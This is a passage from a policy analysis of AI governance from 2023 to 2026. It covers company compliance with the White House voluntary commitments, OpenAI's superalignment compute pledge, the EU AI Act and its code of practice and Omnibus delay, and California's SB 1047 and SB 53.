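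Some of the 2023 order's tasks have since returned in a weaker form. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares it with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Under the newer order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order focuses on what the model could do in cyberattacks. The 2023 order required developers to report, but participation is now voluntary. Trump had revoked the 2023 order, so the return of a similar idea under him suggests that the concern outlasted the legal requirement. However, new cyber capabilities are a more likely reason for its return than anything companies promised in 2023.

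### What the companies could show for their promises

The White House created no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year, and six replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a much more systematic attempt to check all 16 signatories.

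They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. One indicator, for example, was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

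Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their published abstract. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the September group.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 received no points. The average is slightly uncertain because the paper's text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, while its detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%. Either average is very low for something all the companies had promised to do.

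Some of the high scores mean less than they appear to. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

All of these numbers measure public disclosure, not safety. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero on security if it disclosed nothing about it, and it might have good reason not to, since a detailed description of its defences could help an attacker. A company could also earn a point for a published policy that its staff ignored, because the researchers could not check what happened inside the company.

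The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored better because their business practices already fitted the commitments. If so, a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway. The researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months on what they have done about each promise, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

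### A first step or an excuse

People disagreed from the start about how the pledges would affect the chances of a law. The administration presented them as preparation for one. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected binding rules to take time and suggested that the pledges might serve as a framework for them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that voluntary safeguards agreed behind closed doors were not enough. Ee and O'Brien thought the pledges could make a law either more or less likely.

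The administration's account fits its conduct fairly well, since it turned some of the promises into reporting duties within about three months. But officials had announced the order along with the pledges, so the pledges can't have given them the idea. More plausibly, the pledges helped with the order's contents. Officials had a list of dangers that leading companies had already agreed to test for, and it would have been awkward for those companies to argue that they couldn't report on tests they had publicly promised to run.

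It fits Congress much less well. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence from a new oversight body. This would have gone far beyond the pledges, but Congress did not enact it. Almost three years after the first companies signed, the Congressional Research Service was still describing federal testing requirements as something Congress might consider, citing a bill and a discussion draft as examples. If the pledges were preparing the way for a federal statute, they had led to very little by July 2026.

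Congress's failure to pass an AI law does not show that the pledges gave it an excuse. Congress had already spent years debating a general privacy law without passing one, so it would probably have failed to pass an AI law without the pledges too. The senators who proposed licensing evidently did not consider the matter settled. If the pledges and the order had been holding back a law, revoking the order should have revived demand for one. No general federal law followed in the next year and a half, but this is a poor test because the presidency and the Senate had both changed hands.

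If anything from 2023 took pressure off Congress, it was more likely the order than the pledges. Legislators who knew that the largest developers already had to report to the government had less reason to write a reporting requirement into law, much as the 1978 ban on CFC aerosols reduced the pressure to regulate other uses. This is only a guess, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from the usual difficulty of passing any law. The evidence suggests that the pledges influenced the content of an executive order that lasted fifteen months, but had no clear effect on Congress in either direction.

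### A fifth of the computing power

Companies promised to "invest in" security and to advance safety research, but none of the eight commitments specified a sum of money or a share of resources. OpenAI had gone further about two weeks earlier, when it announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) a new team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

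By the following May OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said it had never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips, even though the team's total allocation was far below what the company had promised.

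The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so this is not proof. But it is consistent with what Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned, which was that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources thought the problem had worsened after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the beginning.

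Even inside the company, it was unclear what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have provided almost no computing until 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

The promise also applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its original supply is a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while giving safety research a shrinking share of its computing power.

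Wang and colleagues nonetheless gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research. That was correct under their rules, which counted the company's own publications and excluded press reports and leaks, but it shows how poorly a disclosure score can reflect what happens inside a company. The people who knew most about the missing computing power also had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the paperwork.

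In October 2023 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Lawmakers have adopted much less of this demand than of the demand for transparency. The 2023 order required developers to report their tests and security measures but set no minimum safety budget. California's and New York's laws centre on published frameworks and incident reporting, and neither sets a share of spending. The Congressional Research Service describes the draft Great American AI Act in terms of transparency, assessment and security testing. The EU's code of practice comes closer, since it asks signatories to give the people who manage the most serious risks adequate money and computing power, but it lets each company decide the amount.

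One reason is that legislators had safety frameworks to copy but no successful example of a fixed share. The company behind the best-known promise reportedly broke it within a year, and legislators could not point to any other developer as proof that a fixed share was workable.

A spending rule would also burden developers far more. Publishing a framework takes some staff time and may cause embarrassment later. A developer that gave up a fifth of its computing power couldn't use that share to train or sell its next model, and would worry about rivals that hadn't done the same. A law would bind those rivals too, but every developer would still have a reason to oppose it.

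It is also hard to decide what counts as safety spending. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. After the collapse of Leike's team, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach to safety built on rigorous testing of models and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Under a loose definition, a developer that worked this way could report a very large safety budget without funding any of the long-term research that Leike's team had been set up to do. A regulator can see whether a company has published a document, but to check a spending share it would need access to internal accounts and a defensible way of dividing them. Even an accurate figure would show only how much a company had spent, not whether the research had succeeded.

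Requiring companies to disclose what they spend on safety research, without setting a minimum, would avoid some of these difficulties. It would cost little and fit easily into a transparency law. The rule would still need to define safety research and the total from which the percentage is calculated, so that a company couldn't choose either for itself after making the promise.

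## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union already had a bill while the Biden administration was collecting voluntary promises. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, imposing strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and border control, and requiring little of the rest.

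General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of how the rules developed, notes that the 2021 proposal only expected suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that built products on them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred to regulate these systems only when used for high-risk purposes. Developers could have avoided the Council's rules by forbidding such uses in their terms.

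### The attempt to replace the law with a code

Parliament and the Council had to agree on one text, and the decisive session was due on December 6, 2023. On November 18, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct to govern general-purpose models, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. Developers would publish technical information about their models, including the results of bias studies. The three governments argued that the risks come from applications of AI and not from the technology itself. They also cited principles that the G7 countries had just agreed in the Hiroshima AI Process, using a diplomatic agreement to argue for a weaker law at home.

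The Commission made concessions almost immediately. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes a November 19 Commission proposal under which the most powerful models would face only a non-binding code on top of the basic rules.

Two European start-ups had argued publicly for this outcome. Jonas Andrulis, founder of Germany's Aleph Alpha, said in October that there was no need to regulate the underlying technology at all. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of France's Mistral AI, wanted rules for applications only. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an owner of and adviser to Mistral, warned that the Act could "kill" the company. He had also helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives opposed Parliament's text.

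The evidence of access is better here than in most lobbying cases. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company drew the same distinction between models and applications that the German government later adopted. In France, the founder of Dust, another start-up, went to dinner with President Macron. The founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next.

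Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the start-ups and the large American companies captured the process. This seems too strong, because the French and German governments already wanted national AI industries. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and the state of Baden-Württemberg was using Aleph Alpha's software. The start-ups probably gave ministers an argument and some urgency, but the ministers may not have needed much persuading.

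American developers lobbied too, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. People involved in the talks noticed that the American companies lobbied less towards the end, apparently because Mistral was making their case for them. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and some members of Parliament asked whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. An investment announced after the negotiations doesn't show that the companies coordinated during them, though the timing is suspicious.

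### Why the binding duties survived

The code-only plan lasted about ten days. On November 28 Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent the other governments a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It gave developers binding duties and made following a code one way to show compliance. Parliament and the Council reached an agreement along these lines in the first 22 hours of the December session. The table shows how the demands on developers changed.

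| Text | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Reduce foreseeable risks from every foundation model, with independent experts involved |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 18 | Publish information about their models and follow a code of conduct |
| Spanish compromise, November 28 | Evaluate every general-purpose model; manage wider risks and report incidents for the most capable, presumed to be those above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
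| Final agreement, December 8 | Document every general-purpose model; evaluate it, manage its risks and report incidents if it exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for the news site Euractiv, gives Parliament much of the credit. Its members were united against exempting the most powerful systems and leaving the burden on the smaller companies that used them. Many of those companies agreed. Science|Business quoted the head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, welcoming rules for the models "that dominate the market". Mistral therefore could not claim to speak for European industry, and its opponents in Parliament could argue that binding rules would help European business.

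The three governments could still have blocked the deal when member states voted on it, but their alliance broke down. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was isolated in his coalition. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and was about to host G7 talks on AI. In France, the economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted protection for authors and artists, and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police. Belgium, which had chaired the Council since January, presented the text as take-it-or-leave-it and kept to a tight timetable, partly to limit last-minute lobbying. All 27 governments approved the deal on February 2, 2024.

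The companies failed to get a code in place of the law. But the final Act was better for them than Parliament's version, because it required developers of most models to do little more than document them and respect copyright. Mensch later called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

In the last week of bargaining, negotiators limited the duty to evaluate models to the most capable ones, whereas the Spanish compromise would have applied it to every developer. But they also lowered the computing threshold tenfold, from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This mattered little at first, when GPT-4 was reportedly the only model above the new threshold. By May 2026, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by CSIS, three models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds, so the lower threshold covered about six times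 as many models.

### What the code took from company practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Legislators left that to a code of practice, which the Commission asked a group of independent experts to write. They published it on July 10, 2025, after nine months of work, about two months past the Act's deadline.

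Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other developers have to persuade the Commission by other means. The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter covers the most capable ones.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) had company documents to work from when they drafted that third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by late 2025. METR had already found in August 2024 that every framework it studied set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that the developer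 decides in advance would require stronger protections.

The code adopts this method. Signatories must write a framework, define tiers of risk, test each model against them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. The developer chooses where the tiers lie, as in the companies' own frameworks. The main change is that signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each model explaining why they consider its risk acceptable.

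The code's drafters went further on outside testing than either the companies or the legislators. Some developers had invited outsiders to test their models, but on the developers' own terms. The Act doesn't require outside testing, which a policy director at the Future of Life Institute complained about in December 2023. The code requires it unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. CSIS reports that industry objected that this went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Both exceptions give developers some room to avoid the requirement, especially while few outside bodies can do the testing, but the code still sets a stronger default than most American state laws.

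The duty to report incidents came mainly from the legislators. The November 2023 compromise required developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while CSIS found that industry-led frameworks did not necessarily include such a duty. The code replaced this phrase with specific deadlines, giving developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

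Company practice contributed most to how the code tells developers to assess risk, and much less to the rules on who checks the assessment and what happens after a failure. CSIS cites a comparison by Oxford researchers that found much agreement between the code and companies' published frameworks, but some of that agreement comes from shared advisers. For example, a July 2023 paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI, later became a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter.

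The code may in turn have begun to change company practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, describes the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 as broadly consistent with the code's expectations. In the same revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

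### Lobbying over the code, and who signed it

Developers objected to the drafts of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The third draft, in March, was softer and treated tests for some risks, including large-scale discrimination and disinformation, as optional. Fortune (2025) reported that current and former lawmakers objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, arguing that the Act made these tests mandatory. They warned that a developer with extreme political views could use a model to distort European elections.

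The final code partly addressed their concerns. Every signatory must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies should still consider discrimination, but they have more say over whether it is serious enough to require the same assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl believe that large developers weakened the code through better access to its drafters. In remarks quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, Virkkunen presented the developers' involvement as an advantage, saying the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

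Most leading Western developers signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also included Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had fought the rules in 2023, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers.

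Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to other parts of the code, particularly on copyright, and must show in another way that it meets the duties those parts cover.

Developers don't always accept rules similar to their existing practices. xAI accepted only the chapter of the code that most resembles company frameworks, but Meta refused the entire code even though it had a safety framework of its own. Signing was also a smaller commitment than it might seem, because the legal duties applied anyway.

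### The Omnibus and the duties it delayed

The original Act would have applied the duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2, 2026. Developers of AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, had another year. The Omnibus, a law amending the Act, delayed the first date by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first original deadline. It also tightened the Act by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

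In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In early November Fortune (2025) described a leaked draft that would give companies already using high-risk systems a one-year grace period, and on November 19 the Commission proposed the longer delay.

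The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The high-risk duties are general, and companies need standards to know, for example, how to test a recruitment system for bias. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Its November proposal would have started the duties some months after the standards or equivalent guidance became available, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. This explanation deserves to be taken seriously, because officials who only wanted to please industry could have proposed a plain postponement. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that many national authorities weren't ready either. However, companies supply many of the experts who write the standards,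 so the lateness was not wholly independent of industry.

European companies and governments also wanted relief. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked for more realistic deadlines and for clarity about how the Act overlapped with machinery law. The chief executives of Mistral, SAP, ASML and other large firms met Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and published an article calling for more lenient AI rules, according to The Stack. The industrial firms among them stood to gain directly, because many make or use systems that the high-risk duties cover. Governments that had supported the Act in 2024, and that had votes in the Council, were now asking for more time on the firms' behalf.

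### Pressure from Washington

The American government openly objected to European regulation of technology companies, though most of its formal demands concerned laws other than the AI Act. At the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Ten days later, a White House memorandum threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burdened American firms. An accompanying fact sheet named the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, but not the AI Act.

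The clearest objection to the AI rules themselves came in April 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. It approved the code that summer anyway, with outside testing and incident-reporting deadlines still in it.

Trade talks produced a vaguer commitment. In their joint statement of August 21, 2025, the EU and the United States promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU gave specific assurances about network fees and duties on electronic transmissions. The statement contains no promise to change the AI Act. On November 24, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told European ministers that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on a more balanced approach to digital rules. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus by then,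 so his demand could not have prompted it, though it might have helped the proposal through the later negotiations.

The best evidence of the EU's motives is which duties it chose to delay. Washington and American developers had most reason to want relief from the duties on general-purpose models, since American companies make most of the models covered. CEPA had expected the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems to slip by 12 to 24 months. The duties on models took effect on time in August 2025, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which weigh heavily on European manufacturers and software firms. This is the result we would expect if the delay was due to unfinished standards or pressure from European industry, but not if it was due to American pressure. American pressure may still have made the Commission readier to reopen the Act, and American companies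 that sell recruitment or medical software also benefited from the delay.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal did not postpone the duties on models, probably in part because developers already did much of what those duties required. But the duties also apply to few companies, and they had been in force for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal. It is easier to postpone a duty that hasn't begun. The duty to mark AI-generated content is a better test of the effect of company practice, because the leading American developers had promised in 2023 to develop such marking. The Commission still proposed extra time, until February 2027, for generative systems already on the market. Its code on marking was still unfinished, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a second draft.

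So the proposal for delay included a duty that matched what companies had promised. Whether the guidance was ready explains the pattern better. Company practice may still have mattered indirectly. The experts who wrote the safety chapter could build on companies' existing frameworks and finish in nine months, while the standards bodies had much less to copy and were still working after more than two years. If so, developers' safety work protected the duties on models by making it possible to apply them on time.

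### Enforcement since August 2026

For their first year, the duties on models were legally binding but carried no penalties. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

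The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that did not sign can expect more requests for information, because they have to explain their own methods. Meta is the most prominent of these companies, and xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright.

There was no public sign of a fine or a recall in the first two months, but that is too short a period to judge by, since the Commission would have to gather evidence and hear the company's defence before imposing a penalty. The Commission could also question a developer, or persuade it to change its testing, without saying so publicly.

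## California: from published safety frameworks to a statute

The EU's experts built on safety frameworks that companies had published. The first, according to Williams and Freund, was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then promises. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would protect it better against misuse and theft, or pause development and release if it couldn't do so in time.

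Anthropic grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

In a review of the policy two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped competitors would adopt similar policies, which might then become industry standards or inform laws. It had also expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic wrote this after several laws had passed, so hindsight may have shaped its account of the plan. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks, within a few months by Anthropic's account.

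### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, addressed some of the same issues as the company frameworks but put a regulator in charge. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of its successor, the bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, an outside auditor, and the ability to shut a dangerous model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the rules on which models the law covered.

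SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models roughly resembled Anthropic's pledge to pause. But under the bill, the state could have challenged a developer's judgement that a model was safe enough, whereas under the pledge Anthropic judged its own models.

When Newsom vetoed the bill that September, he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence, and pointed to work under way at state agencies and the federal AI Safety Institute. The passages the committee quotes from his veto message don't mention voluntary promises by companies, so if anything reassured him that a law could wait, it seems to have been other government work.

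Governor Newsom's argument about small models matched one that business groups had made against SB 1047. It probably wasn't decisive, because a year later he signed a bill that covered small developers no better, putting its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He more likely changed his mind because the new bill was far less demanding.

### The expert group between the two bills

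After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to study how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report in June 2025.

The group recommended that developers disclose their models' risks and how they address those risks. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer, and noted that AI developers know more about their models than anyone else. It also supported incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation.

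The order of events suggests that the report shaped the law. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had already passed the Senate 37–0, but it was much narrower then. That July, *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) still described the bill as covering whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the transparency duties afterwards, and the committee drew largely on the working group's recommendations to explain them.

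Company practice probably reached the bill partly through the working group. Leading developers had been publishing frameworks for well over a year when its members were writing, so a recommendation to disclose risks and safeguards described something those developers already did. The committee named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as inspirations for SB 53, but did not name any company's framework. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will become its first chief global affairs officer. This doesn't show that the company influenced his report, but it is another example of the small number of people who move between the institutions that write these rules and the companies that follow them.

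### SB 53 beside its predecessor

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

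The table compares the main duties in the two bills. Unless otherwise noted, the SB 53 duties apply to "large frontier developers", the companies above the revenue threshold.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt safety protocols before training | Publish a safety framework and follow it | About a dozen developers had published frameworks |
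| Risk assessment | Assess possible harm before release and keep the results | Publish a summary with each new model | Leading developers published assessments, in varying detail |
| Protection of model weights | Put cybersecurity safeguards in place before training | Describe the safeguards in the framework | Companies promised this in 2023 but disclosed little |
| Dangerous models | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No equivalent | Anthropic had pledged to pause |
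| Outside checks | Hire a third-party auditor | Describe how the company uses outside evaluators | Some developers invited outside testers on their own terms |
| Computing clusters | Operators check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No equivalent | Outside the scope of developers' own frameworks |
| Whistleblowers | Staff may report violations to the state | Protection for certain staff, plus an anonymous internal channel | Anthropic had an anonymous channel |

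SB 53 kept the subjects on which companies already published something and dropped most of those on which the state would have overruled the companies. The clearest example of existing practice becoming law is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish when it releases a new model. A developer can comply by putting the required information in a system card, which leading companies already used to describe a new model's abilities and test results.

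The law still affected companies that already had frameworks, because they now have to follow them. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, which company frameworks often did not require. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

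SB 53's rule on internal use, at least, seems to have come before any established practice. Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports covering some internal models in February 2026, after the law took effect, and Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way. They thought the reports broadly matched what the law required, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for introducing them.

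SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.002% for one with $50 billion, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused serious harm could have paid 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, rising to 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. The two laws' penalties are not strictly comparable, because SB 1047's would have applied to harm or imminent danger, whereas a company can breach SB 53 by failing to publish a document.

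### What the legislature cut

SB 53 was weaker when it passed than it had been in the summer of 2025. The committee listed the changes made since its earlier vote and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Version of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Strictest duties above $100 million in revenue | Strictest duties above $500 million |
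| Penalties of up to $10 million | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| The attorney general could change by regulation which developers the law covered | The Department of Technology advises the legislature on changes |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Protection for employees only |
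| Wider ban on misleading statements | Exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |

Legislators also narrowed the definition of some critical incidents and barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

It is harder to establish who asked for each cut. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required in frameworks and transparency reports, which is fairly good evidence that they had wanted those changes. They also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, so they presumably welcomed the reduction from $10 million too.

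The committee attributed the removal of the audits to "opposition concerns" without naming anyone. Business groups are the most likely opponents, especially since New York's audit requirement met fierce opposition, but this is an inference. The working group can't have been the reason, because it had emphasised independent evaluation. The audits were also easy to give up because they were more than four years away, and no company had to change its plans when they were removed.

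The higher revenue threshold in SB 53 was closer to Anthropic's position than to that of the trade associations or the governor's expert working group. Anthropic had proposed limiting federal transparency rules to the largest developers, and it praised SB 53 for sparing start-ups. The trade associations argued that a law about dangerous models should not depend on the size of the developer, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The working group had also cautioned against such thresholds. Legislators had their own reasons to protect start-ups, so Anthropic may have been agreeing with them rather than persuading them.

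### Who supported it

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, three days after the last amendments. The company said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was that competition would put companies under growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less as models became more powerful. It argued that a law would hold all of them to the same standard. In December, it added that SB 53 ensured companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" once competition intensified.

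Anthropic had a commercial interest in binding its rivals to practices it already paid for, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Google dropped its promise on weapons, citing competition, which is the sort of retreat Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic also wanted the bill to require more detail about tests and to let regulators update the rules, though the amendments had just moved it in the other direction on both. Its suggested improvements did not include audits.

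Anthropic is the only individual frontier developer on the committee's list of registered positions. The opposition came from associations such as the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association, while the groups behind the joint letter opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. An association can oppose a bill without any member publicly doing so, and the list doesn't show which members, if any, wanted these associations to oppose this one.

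The groups behind the joint letter did not get everything they wanted. The law kept the revenue threshold, the quarterly summaries, the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the separate whistleblower rules, all of which they had opposed. The bill's supporters had also changed the argument by September. The companies most affected had already published frameworks, so it would have been difficult to claim that publishing one was impossible. The joint letter concentrated instead on trade secrets, deadlines and fines. Existing practice seems to have protected the core of the bill, while the audits, which had no similar practice behind them, had been removed.

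### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. Employees can sue to enforce these provisions, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under the rest of the law, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

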